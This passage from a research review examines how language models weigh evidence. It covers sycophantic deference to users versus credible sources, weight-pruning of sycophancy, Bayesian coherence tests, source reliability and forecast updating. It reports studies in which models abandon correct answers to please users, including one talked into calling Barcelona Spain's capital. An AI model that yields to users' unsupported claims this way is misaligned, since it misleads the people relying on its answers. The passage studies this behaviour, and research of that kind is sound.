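In the city experiment the adviser is always another language model, whereas Shapira and colleagues kept the claim fixed and varied who made it. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that the models could otherwise answer, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the claim convincing, they chose the wrong option that a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible.

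Models changed their answers far more often in response to an apparently credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or several sources in agreement, than in response to the user's own belief. The user had more influence than an unnamed friend or stranger. A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models followed it nearly as often when they had only the user's report of it. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's.

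The models adopted the source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a higher accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%), which is the right direction. But the experiment only counts adopted answers, so it can't show whether the models changed their beliefs by the right amount. That amount also depends on how the source's errors are distributed, which the prompts leave out. Suppose a source with 90% accuracy endorses one of ten options, and the model had given that option 3% and its own answer 95%. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its claim multiplies the odds of the endorsed option against the model's answer by 81, and the model should switch. If all its errors fall on that one tempting option, the factor is 9 and the model should keep its answer.

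Confident wording has a similar effect to credentials. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave models acting as judges a planted remark about the item they were judging. Decisive wording had about 2.9 times the effect of hedged wording. Citing a named human expert had the most influence and citing an earlier verdict by a language model had the least, but even a claim with no source moved the judges substantially. Speakers who hedge are presumably right less often, so models should give their claims somewhat less weight, though nobody has measured how much less.

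### Resisting users and resisting good sources

A model that gives way to users less often than another may be better at telling weak evidence from strong, or it may just be harder to persuade. To check this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong and where the user or the source endorsed the correct answer, which made up half of the questions in the comparison.

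| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also rejected most of what credible sources told it, including corrections, and a source's credentials raised its adoption rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. This may be because Opus 5 started with more confidence in its answers. If so, its confidence could have fallen a long way without changing its answers, and the counts would not show it.

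Shapira and colleagues added system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. The models then deferred to the user less often, but they also followed credible sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A difference in initial confidence cannot explain this change, because it occurred within individual models. Anyone who tests a remedy for sycophancy should therefore also test whether the model still accepts good corrections.

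How much a model should defer also depends on what it already knows. For their arithmetic questions, Kawada and Kellis estimated how reliable a source must be to improve a model's accuracy if its wrong answers are near misses. When the models knew very little, even a source that gave only near misses helped eight of the nine, presumably because a near miss still gives some information about the right answer. For five models, there was a range of higher competence in which a source whose errors were near misses lowered accuracy however reliable it was. A single rate of deference therefore cannot suit both questions a model knows very little about and questions it knows more about.

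Shapira and colleagues then looked for a common mechanism inside two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected cases in which each model had given in to a user's unsupported claim. For each weight (one of the billions of numbers learned during training), they estimated how much removing it would suppress those responses. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the others to zero. None of the examples they used to choose the weights involved an outside source.

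The table shows how far the log-odds of the claimed answer rose before and after this pruning.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Pruning weakened the response to reliable sources as well as to users, and in Llama the largest loss was in useful corrections. General abilities changed little, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases with reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore depend partly on the same weights, but some weights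 may be specific to users.

Shapira and colleagues measured the size of these changes without setting a warranted amount to compare them with. If there are four options and a source with 90% accuracy spreads its errors evenly, its answer warrants a log-odds rise of ln 27, or about 3.3. Llama's rise of 6.5 looks like twice that. However, the models' probabilities are uncalibrated, and Qwen's rise of 25 would mean that one sentence had multiplied the odds by about 70 billion. Kumaran and colleagues found a calibration constant for Gemma 3 12B that is also 3.3. Dividing Llama's rise by that constant would reduce it to 2.0, which is below the warranted amount and would make the over-update an under-update.

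The comparison between speakers is more robust because such a constant cancels out. A wrong claim from the user moved Llama 86% as far as the same claim from a reliable source, and Qwen 66% as far. If the reliable source is right 90% of the time and the models give it the right weight, then Llama treats an ordinary user as right 85% of the time, and Qwen 74%. That is a lot of trust to place in a user who gives no reasons, though it would be appropriate for some users.

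### Whether models agree in order to please

Shapira and colleagues treat factual sycophancy as a failure to weigh evidence. The more common explanation is that models have learned to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues describe earlier studies which found that human raters give higher scores to responses that affirm the user, as do preference models, which developers train to predict such ratings. Training a language model on those scores then rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

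In the audience test, some prompts told the models that the user would see their answer and could reply, while others told them that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. To check that the models could use this information, a separate task had a best choice that depended on whether the user would receive the response.

This is good evidence that the model does not adjust its answer to whoever is watching, but weaker evidence that it does not agree out of habit. If training rewarded agreement in millions of conversations, the model might agree automatically, even when told that nobody will be pleased. Both versions of the prompt also stated that approval would not affect the score, which could have reduced any attempt to please in both.

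The best evidence for approval-seeking comes from the same paper. Some of its prompts contained a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A person may hope for an answer whether or not it is right, so a wish has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the model's answer. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed in the original models, with and without a system prompt against sycophancy.

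| What the user expresses | Llama, original | Llama, with prompt | Qwen, original | Qwen, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief or doubt | 57% | 22% | 51% | 48% |
| A wish | 58% | 4% | 74% | 42% |
| A disagreement with a stated reason | 90% | 79% | 72% | 70% |

Wishes changed at least as many answers as beliefs did. Giving evidence too much weight does not easily explain this, unless the models took the wish as a hint or an instruction. The system prompt also reduced the effect of wishes far more than the effect of beliefs or reasons, which suggests that more than one process is involved. But pruning reduced the effects of wishes and beliefs alike. Both models are small and old, so the experiment needs repeating on frontier models.

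Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) report more extreme cases in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, where they tried to talk models out of plain facts without offering any evidence against them. In one conversation, the experimenter established that the user and the model were friends and that friendship requires trust, and the model then accepted the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026, and some of the newer models resisted longer. The researchers chose each message in response to the model's last reply, so these conversations show that social pressure can work but not how often it does.

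Other results are hard to explain as sycophancy. The adviser in the city experiment was not the user, yet its opposing advice still had too much influence. Kumaran and colleagues add that a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as much as to disagreement, though the ceiling on supporting advice weakens this argument. If sycophancy were the main cause, models should also be more confident in an answer when it comes from the user, but the six open-weight models were less confident.

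Neither explanation covers everything, so it is useful to measure how much each contributes. Comparing how the model responds to a claim when it is attributed to the user and when it is attributed to a third party gives a first estimate, and Atwell and colleagues build their coherence test around that comparison. But the comparison only works if both speakers seem equally reliable, and a user may know more about their own question than a third party does.

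Two other designs would better separate over-weighting the user's statements from trying to please the user. In the first, the user hopes for one answer but believes another, for example "I hope it's A, but I think it's B". A model that over-weights statements will move towards B, and a model that tries to please may move towards A. In the second, the user has a record of being mostly wrong. If a user is right only 20% of the time on two-option questions and says A, a model that gave B 80% should raise B to 94%. A model that merely gave the user's words too much weight would raise B above 94%, while a model trying to please would move towards A.

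### Reliable sources and popular ones

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can judge how accurate a source is without being told, as they must outside an experiment. They asked questions with numerical answers, recorded the model's estimate, and then told it that a named news outlet had given a particular figure. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 outlets varied separately in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of existing ratings. Thirteen models, the newest being GPT-5 from 2025, completed about 670,000 trials.

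The size of the update was barely correlated with the outlet's popularity (rank correlation 0.07) or its reliability (0.03). The questions ranged from percentages to national statistics, so differences in scale could have hidden a stronger relationship. Comparing outlets of different reliability that made the same claim about the same question avoids this problem. In these comparisons, the more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time for every model, where chance would give 50%.

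The wording might have caused this result, since Jhang found that presenting evidence as something "someone said" can weaken or even reverse an update. To check this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had verified the outlet's statement, or showed them the statement as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar.

A model could fail this test because it rates the outlets inaccurately or because its updates don't follow its own ratings. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability before updating. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so they were only partly accurate. The models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.09 with the published ones. The researchers treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings, but part of it is legitimate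 because the right update also depends on how far the claim is from the model's estimate and how sure the model was.

Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable outlets, but they were better at changing their estimates more when a claim was closer to the truth than their own estimate. GPT-5 scored highest on this second measure, with a correlation of 0.22. The measure judges updates partly by outcome, since the model does not have the true answer when it responds. A model may score well because it has more information about the subject, or because it can detect when its own estimate is poor, even if it has no information about the source.

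Asking models to rate a source's reliability first improves their updating with little extra effort. A prompt to combine their prior with the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also made models favour reliable outlets more, but they over-updated and abandoned more correct answers.

The contrast with the stated-accuracy experiments suggests that models use a record in the prompt more readily than a reputation they have to recall. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned whom to trust from a history of earlier interactions. Its own experiment uses fictional informants, so that the model has no existing opinion of them, gives them a record of accuracy, and varies the subject of the claim they then make. The subject matters because a source can be reliable on one topic and not on another, which an overall rating does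 not show. A test of a search assistant should include both real outlets without records and invented outlets with them. If the model fails only with the real outlets, supplying a record for each may help, but if it fails with both, it needs to learn how to use a record.

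## Checking updates against the model's own probabilities

An experimenter can run the coherence test described earlier even when a user's remark or a news report has no agreed likelihood ratio. The experimenter uses the model's prior and its two likelihoods (the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false) to compute an implied posterior, then compares it with the posterior the model gave.

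### A case with four answers

In the missed-delivery example, suppose a model gives a 10% prior probability that the supplier is going bankrupt. It gives a missed delivery a probability of 60% if the supplier is going bankrupt and 15% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds should rise from 0.11 to 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. If the model instead gives a posterior of 45%, its log-odds have risen by 2.00, whereas its own probabilities imply a rise of 1.39. The model has over-updated, with an update ratio of 1.44.

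The ratio is sensitive to errors in the likelihoods, especially in the smaller one. In the table, only the probability that a sound supplier misses a delivery varies.

| Probability of a missed delivery from a sound supplier | Implied posterior | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 15% | 31% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.8 |

A model that rounds to the nearest 5% could give any of these answers after a small change in wording. The experimenter should therefore repeat the likelihood questions as often as the others, and ask each of the four questions in a separate copy of the conversation.

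Atwell and colleagues also ask the model for a fifth number, the overall probability of the evidence. In the supplier case, the other answers imply 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9, or 19.5%. If the model's answer is 30%, its probabilities are already inconsistent, and the experimenter can't attribute the whole discrepancy to the update.

Another check needs no likelihoods and uses the martingale property, which Yamin and colleagues call the law of iterated expectation. Under this property, the average of the model's possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation, should equal its prior. For example, a model might start with a prior of 10%, then give 45% after a missed delivery and 5% after a punctual one. If a missed delivery has a probability of 19.5%, the weighted average is about 13%, which is above the prior. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can truthfully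 hold beliefs that fail such a test, so a failure does not prove that the stated probabilities are insincere.

### Correlation, slope and squared error

Imran and colleagues avoid stated numbers by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to text. In one of their examples, the conversation has been about literary styles, the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers", and the claim is the speaker's favourite author. Nobody can list every possible author, so they compare two at a time, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare:

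expected update = ln [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = ln [P(Austen | evidence) / P(Shakespeare | evidence)] − ln [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over all cases. Imran and colleagues computed it from 6,460 cases, which combined claims, such as authors or philosophical schools, with evidence and conversation histories. GPT-4o wrote the claims, evidence and histories. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models listed in each of five families. All the models had only been pretrained.

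| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.477 to 0.595 | 0.351 to 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 to 12.0 | 0.505 to 0.681 | 0.340 to 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 to 10.3 | 0.594 to 0.688 | 0.295 to 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.658 to 0.739 | 0.381 to 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 to 14.8 | 0.667 to 0.743 | 0.390 to 0.482 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. But the largest Qwen model updated in the direction its own likelihoods implied in only 76% of cases.

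A correlation does not measure the size of the updates. Suppose the expected updates are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model that moves by −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 has a correlation of 1, although it always moves half as far as it should. A model that moves twice as far as it should also has a correlation of 1. The slope of the fitted line is 0.5 for the first model and 2 for the second. The two measures can disagree in practice, since the larger GPT-2 model has the higher correlation but the lower slope. When one of the two claims is always the user's, the experimenter should also report the intercept, because a model that adds a constant amount in the user's favour to every correct update still has a correlation and a slope of 1.

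Random errors in the expected updates flatten the slope. If such errors caused all the scatter for the largest Qwen model, the corrected slope would be 0.482/0.743², or 0.87. The model would then still under-update, but by much less than the raw slope suggests.

Squared error has the advantage of penalising updates of the wrong size, but it gives a perfect score to a model that assigns every token the same probability, because that model's expected and observed updates are both zero. When Imran and colleagues used squared error, larger models deviated more from Bayes' rule, the opposite of the trend in the coefficient. Both results can be true if larger models make bigger and better-directed updates, since bigger updates leave room for bigger errors. Imran and colleagues suspect that an error-based measure also explains why a 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 no more consistent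 with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. The claim that larger models update more coherently therefore depends on the measure, and this evidence for it only covers models with up to 15 billion parameters.

### How large the discrepancies are

Instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025 often gave posteriors far from the ones their other answers implied. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models on 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. They gave the model the first group, for example one pregnancy and a glucose level of 106, and asked whether the patient would count as diabetic, T or F. The token probabilities of the two letters gave the prior. They then added the remaining measurements in the same conversation and asked again to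 get the posterior. They also elicited the two likelihoods and combined them with the prior to compute the implied posterior.

The mean squared difference between the implied and the elicited posterior was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correspond to root-mean-square differences of 24 points for Llama and 33 to 50 points for the others. Pal and colleagues give 30 points as the largest average difference. If that figure and the 0.25 both belong to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst model, most of its differences must have been close to either 0 or 100 points. The two posteriors would then have been nearly opposite for about a quarter of the patients. This would fit the problem described earlier, that one-letter answers can measure a model's choice instead of its degree of belief.

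Atwell and colleagues found discrepancies of similar size when models stated their probabilities as percentages. Their three tasks were forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a particular culture. For the cultural task, the evidence was the country where the action takes place. An OpenAI model wrote the evidence for the other two. Two annotators checked a sample of that evidence and rated 77% of it high quality for the conversations and 92% for the moral stories. The root mean squared difference ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 27.

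The wording of the question affected these figures as much as the choice of model did. When Atwell and colleagues asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, GPT-4o mini's discrepancy rose from 20 to 42 points. Current reasoning models may do considerably better, since reasoning improved consistency in the twenty-questions test by Filbry and colleagues.

### Adding a user's opinion

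In their BASIL framework, Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its posterior in three versions. The neutral version gives only the evidence. The third-party version adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the user version replaces the name with "I". Their first metric is the change in log-odds between versions, and they use the change from the third-party version to the user version to measure deference to the user in particular. Their second metric is the change in the root mean squared difference from the implied posterior.

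They then divided the items by whether the model's neutral answer was above the implied posterior (over-updated) or below it (under-updated). The table uses single stated percentages. Its last three columns compare the user version with the neutral one, in percentage points.

| Model | Log-odds, neutral to third party | Log-odds, third party to user | Error, all items | Error, over-updated items | Error, under-updated items |
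|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | +5.9 | +7.2 | −20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | +3.7 | +21.3 | −8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | −3.2 | +8.1 | −35.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | +1.6 | +6.8 | −16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | −1.2 | +9.7 | −10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | +0.4 | +3.2 | −9.1 |

Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party would raise a 50% probability to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B and to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini's probability changed mostly because someone held the opinion, and who held it made little difference.

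The error over all items changed little for most models because the user's remarks increased the error on some items and reduced it on others. Suppose the implied posterior for the supplier's bankruptcy is 31%, and the user says "I believe they're going bankrupt". If the model's neutral answer was 45% and the remark raises it to 55%, the error grows from 14 points to 24. If the neutral answer was 20% and the remark raises it to 30%, the error shrinks from 11 points to 1. Atwell and colleagues call the second case a compensatory distortion, since the model ends up nearer the right number for a bad reason. A tester looking only at the total error could wrongly conclude that pressure from users does no harm.

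Part of this result is arithmetic. Raising an answer that is already above the reference must increase its error, so the useful information is in the size of the changes. Chance also accounts for some of the fall in error on under-updated items. Some neutral answers are too low only because of noise, and asking again would bring them closer to the reference even without a user's influence. Repeating the neutral question with slightly different wording would show how much of the fall is due to chance and should be subtracted.

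The second metric also uses the same implied posterior in all three versions, calculated with likelihoods for the original evidence only. It therefore counts any weight the model gives to the user's opinion as a departure from Bayes' rule, even if the user is well informed. To judge whether that weight is appropriate, the experimenter would also have to elicit the two likelihoods of the user's statement.

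Atwell and colleagues found that correcting only the priors for miscalibration increased the error, while correcting the posteriors by the same factor in the odds reduced it. The supplier case shows why the two belong together. If calibration raises the 10% prior to 20% and leaves the 45% posterior alone, the update ratio falls from 1.44 to 0.86, and an over-updating model appears to under-update. Applying the same factor to the posterior raises it to 65% and keeps the ratio at 1.44. (Atwell and colleagues also use coherence as a training signal.)

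A weaker test of coherence under pressure requires no likelihoods. If a user makes the same objection to every answer, and on any question is as likely to object to a right answer as to a wrong one, the model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between the model's confidence and how often it kept its answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, even the sign of the correlation depended on how confidence was measured: it was −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with confidence counted from 100 samples.

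### Which posterior is closer to the truth

When a model's stated and implied posteriors differ, either could be the better estimate. In the diabetes experiment, the implied posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one for every model except GPT-4o. For those six models, the prior also predicted the diagnosis better than the stated posterior, so the extra measurements made their stated predictions worse.

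Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, report a different result. They treat a language model as a rule for processing information and compare several ways for it to incorporate evidence. They measure the information processing gap, which they define as the deviation from Bayesian updates. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic descriptions of the world are wrong.

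In the supplier case, suppose a missed delivery is really ten times as likely from a supplier that is going bankrupt as from one that isn't. The correct posterior is then 53%. The model's direct answer of 45% is much closer to this than the 31% implied by its stated likelihoods. The model may have learned how strongly a missed delivery suggests bankruptcy without being able to state the two likelihoods accurately. Forcing its answer to match those likelihoods would make the answer less accurate.

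When outcomes are known, an experimenter should score both the stated and implied posteriors against them. If the implied posterior does better, the model judges the evidence well enough but combines it badly, and a program could combine it instead. If the stated posterior does better, the elicited likelihoods are more likely to be the problem. The diabetes study and the work by Chen and colleagues together suggest that neither pattern always holds.

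The likelihoods can also come from another model. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a game from trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor reveals the evidence in three rounds, and a language model acting as the court estimates the probability of guilt. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece of evidence pointed to guilt, and human raters largely agreed with it. For trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues combined these ratings into a posterior and compared it with the posteriors of six models that saw only descriptions of the evidence. The correlation was moderate for large models, such as GPT-5, and weaker for small ones.

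This design avoids asking the tested model for likelihoods, but a discrepancy may mean only that the tested model and Gemini rate the testimony differently. Asking the tested model for its own likelihoods in the same trials would show whether it disagrees about the evidence or fails to combine it correctly. Cheng and colleagues also found that a prompt can change how strongly a model responds to evidence. When the evidence least favourable to conviction was shown first, GPT-5 convicted in 22% of cases after one round if told to follow Bayes' rule, and in 40% if told to give the evidence extra weight.

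### Likelihoods of zero

The method fails when a model gives the evidence a probability of 0% under one of the hypotheses. This happened in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), which repeated a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of people. In one scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that each is the doctor, learns that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

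Many people answered that a few nurses perform surgery, but the models answered exactly 0% in 99% to 100% of trials. In a second scenario, about pilots and flight attendants who talk to air traffic control, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100% from any prior, so every lower answer counts as an under-update. For example, a model that starts at 70%, says that 40% of doctors and no nurses perform surgery, and ends at 95% has under-updated by this measure. Clipping the 0% to a small positive number is as arbitrary as clipping a stated 100%.

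| Value that replaces 0% | Implied posterior | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.35 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.25 |

The model is within five percentage points of the implied posterior in every row, and Vitali and Banaji describe both models as close to optimal in practice. But measured in log-odds, the model made between a quarter and over half of the implied update. An experimenter can ask for likelihoods per 10,000 cases, or ask directly how many times more common the evidence is in one group. Choosing evidence that is plausible under both hypotheses is safer still.

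The order of the questions also mattered, because the models answered them all in one conversation. When Claude estimated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, but when it gave its prior and posterior first, the median posterior was 95%. Asking about the likelihoods made Claude more coherent, which is another reason to use separate copies.

After the probability questions, GPT-4o and Claude judged a person who said a man was more likely than a woman to be a doctor, having learned that both performed surgery. They rated the person's intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on scales from 1 to 7. The median ratings were 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, compared with 3 to 4 from people. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used the same kind of base rates themselves. But if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly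 doctors, and the person's statement is false. The low accuracy ratings are therefore consistent with the likelihoods the models gave in the hospital scenario, though this does not explain the fairness ratings.

### Coherent answers that are still wrong

A model can pass the self-consistency test with any likelihood ratio, as long as its update matches that ratio. The four models in the table all start with a 10% probability of the supplier's bankruptcy and pass perfectly.

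| Missed delivery if going bankrupt | Missed delivery if sound | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 15% | 31% |
| 60% | 6% | 53% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |

The first model ignores the evidence, and the last treats a single late lorry as near proof. A model that always gives in to users can also pass a test of coherence. If it assigns a 99% probability to a user asserting a claim when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, Bayes' rule requires it to abandon an answer it held at 95% when a user contradicts it. The model is wrong about how reliable users are, but the test doesn't detect this because it takes the model's estimate of their reliability as given.

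The experimenter therefore has to check some of the likelihoods against real data. Company records, for example, could show how often sound suppliers miss deliveries. The experimenter can also include evidence that plainly has a likelihood ratio of 1, which should leave the model's confidence unchanged. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o supporting text that belonged to a different question. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and GPT-4o's from 92.5% to 86%. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave each time, and GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so some of the drop in confidence may reflect a switch to worse answers. Asking about one fixed answer before and after the irrelevant text would remove that ambiguity.

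## Checking updates when nobody knows the right answer

A tester with records of missed deliveries can check a model's likelihoods against them, but no such records exist for most news stories or moral arguments. Researchers can instead use other people's judgments as the standard, such as those of a crowd of forecasters, or collect many of the model's updates and look for patterns that a rational reasoner's updates would not have.

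### Forecasts before and after a news story

EvolveCast uses the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus as its standard. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question and a news item. They asked each model for a probability twice, first giving it the date the question opened, and then a later date and a short news item from that date. They compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the crowd's forecast between the same two dates.

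The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three were trained to reason before answering. When the models stated their confidence, the best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases. The three models without reasoning training did so in 22% to 26%. The root-mean-square difference between the model's change and the crowd's was 15 or 16 percentage points for every model. All six were further from the crowd after the news than before it.

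Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond much too weakly to news. Their measures of update size do not establish this, because a squared error does not show whether a model moved its forecast too far or not far enough. The reasoning models also often changed their forecasts when the crowd's forecast had stayed the same, which does not look like a weak response.

The comparison has other problems. The crowd's change reflects everything that happened between the two dates, while the model saw one news item, so a smaller change may have been right. Giving the larger reasoning models every item in order did not help, and their agreement with the crowd's direction fell by three points. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but even the smallest shift in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns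 100% into 73%. A rise from 50% to 90% then counts as a rise to only 70%, while a fall from 50% to 10% counts as a fall to 9%, so a model that copied the crowd exactly would seem to over-react to some good news by a factor of two.

The task may be hard partly because the model has to state two probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, up from 34%. Anyone who repeats the test on a current model should ask for percentages, leave the crowd's numbers unscaled, and give the model all the news from the period. The slope of the model's changes against the crowd's would then show whether the model updates too little.

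### Whether the crowd is good enough to be the standard

Yuan and colleagues support their choice of standard with Metaculus's record over five years, in which about half of the observed frequencies fell inside the 90% interval around perfect calibration. About 90% should fall inside if the crowd is perfectly calibrated, so this record is weaker support than they suggest.

The crowd was still a sensible standard for small models in 2025, but it is a doubtful one for the best current systems. Metaculus runs regular contests between the best bots and a team of professional forecasters, who answered 99 of the questions in spring 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), an overview of these contests and other analyses, reports that the professionals outperform the bots, but that the bots are close to the Metaculus crowd in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached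 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI systems have probably caught up with elite human forecasters on another benchmark. If a model forecasts about as well as the crowd and their updates differ, either update could be wrong.

These results do not show that bots revise their forecasts well. Metaculus (2026) notes that its normal bot tournaments do not require updating, so a bot can do well by making one good forecast per question, even if it responds badly to later news.

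Market prices are probably a stronger standard where they exist. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A tester has to hide the prices from the model, which could otherwise copy them.

### Asking people whether an update was proportionate

For arguments about controversial topics, there is no market price or outcome to check a model's updates against, but people can read the conversation and judge the response. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this method to check whether a model playing the audience in a study of persuasion updated sensibly. DeepSeek R1 argued for a claim over three rounds, and Llama 3.1 8B reported its stance after each one. Forty-five people then judged 149 transcripts and found Llama's updates reasonable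 in both direction and proportion, a statistically significant result.

This is weak evidence that the updates were the right size. Statistical significance doesn't show how close the updates came to what the raters would have done. The arguments that persuaded the model may also persuade the raters, and people's updates depart from Bayes' rule in the ways described earlier. Ratings like these can help identify absurd reactions, but probably not a model that changes its beliefs half as much as it should.

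### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

The second approach uses the martingale property and needs no outside standard. Under this property, a rational reasoner's expected change in confidence is zero, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today.

In the worked case, the prior is 80%, so the source will say B with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% and A with probability 38%. For an exact Bayesian and three faulty reasoners, the table shows the average of each reasoner's two possible posteriors, weighted by these probabilities.

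| Reasoner | Belief in B if the source says B | Belief in B if the source says A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 90.3% | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Evidence weight 2 | 95.6% | 42.4% | 75.4% |
| Evidence weight 0.5 | 85.9% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Prior weight 0.4 | 80.2% | 42.7% | 66.0% |

If a claim starts at 80%, a reasoner who gives the evidence twice its proper weight lowers its confidence by almost five percentage points on average. An observer who knew this could predict a drop in confidence without knowing what the source would say. If the claim starts at 20%, the same reasoner raises its confidence by almost five points on average, so doubling the weight moves beliefs towards 50%. Halving the weight moves them away from 50%, but by less than one point on average.

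The usual test plots the change in belief against the prior for many claims and fits a straight line:

change in belief = intercept + slope × prior

For a rational reasoner, both the intercept and the slope are zero. With priors of 20% and 80% and the same source, a model that gives the evidence twice its proper weight has a slope of −0.15, and one that gives it half has a slope of +0.03. The slope also depends on how strong the evidence was, so it is not an update ratio. It detects over-updating much better than under-updating. A model that ignores all evidence passes, since its expected change is zero whatever its prior.

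### Entrenchment during reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this regression to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. They received no new evidence while reasoning, so the "update" is the change in belief from one step of written reasoning to the next.

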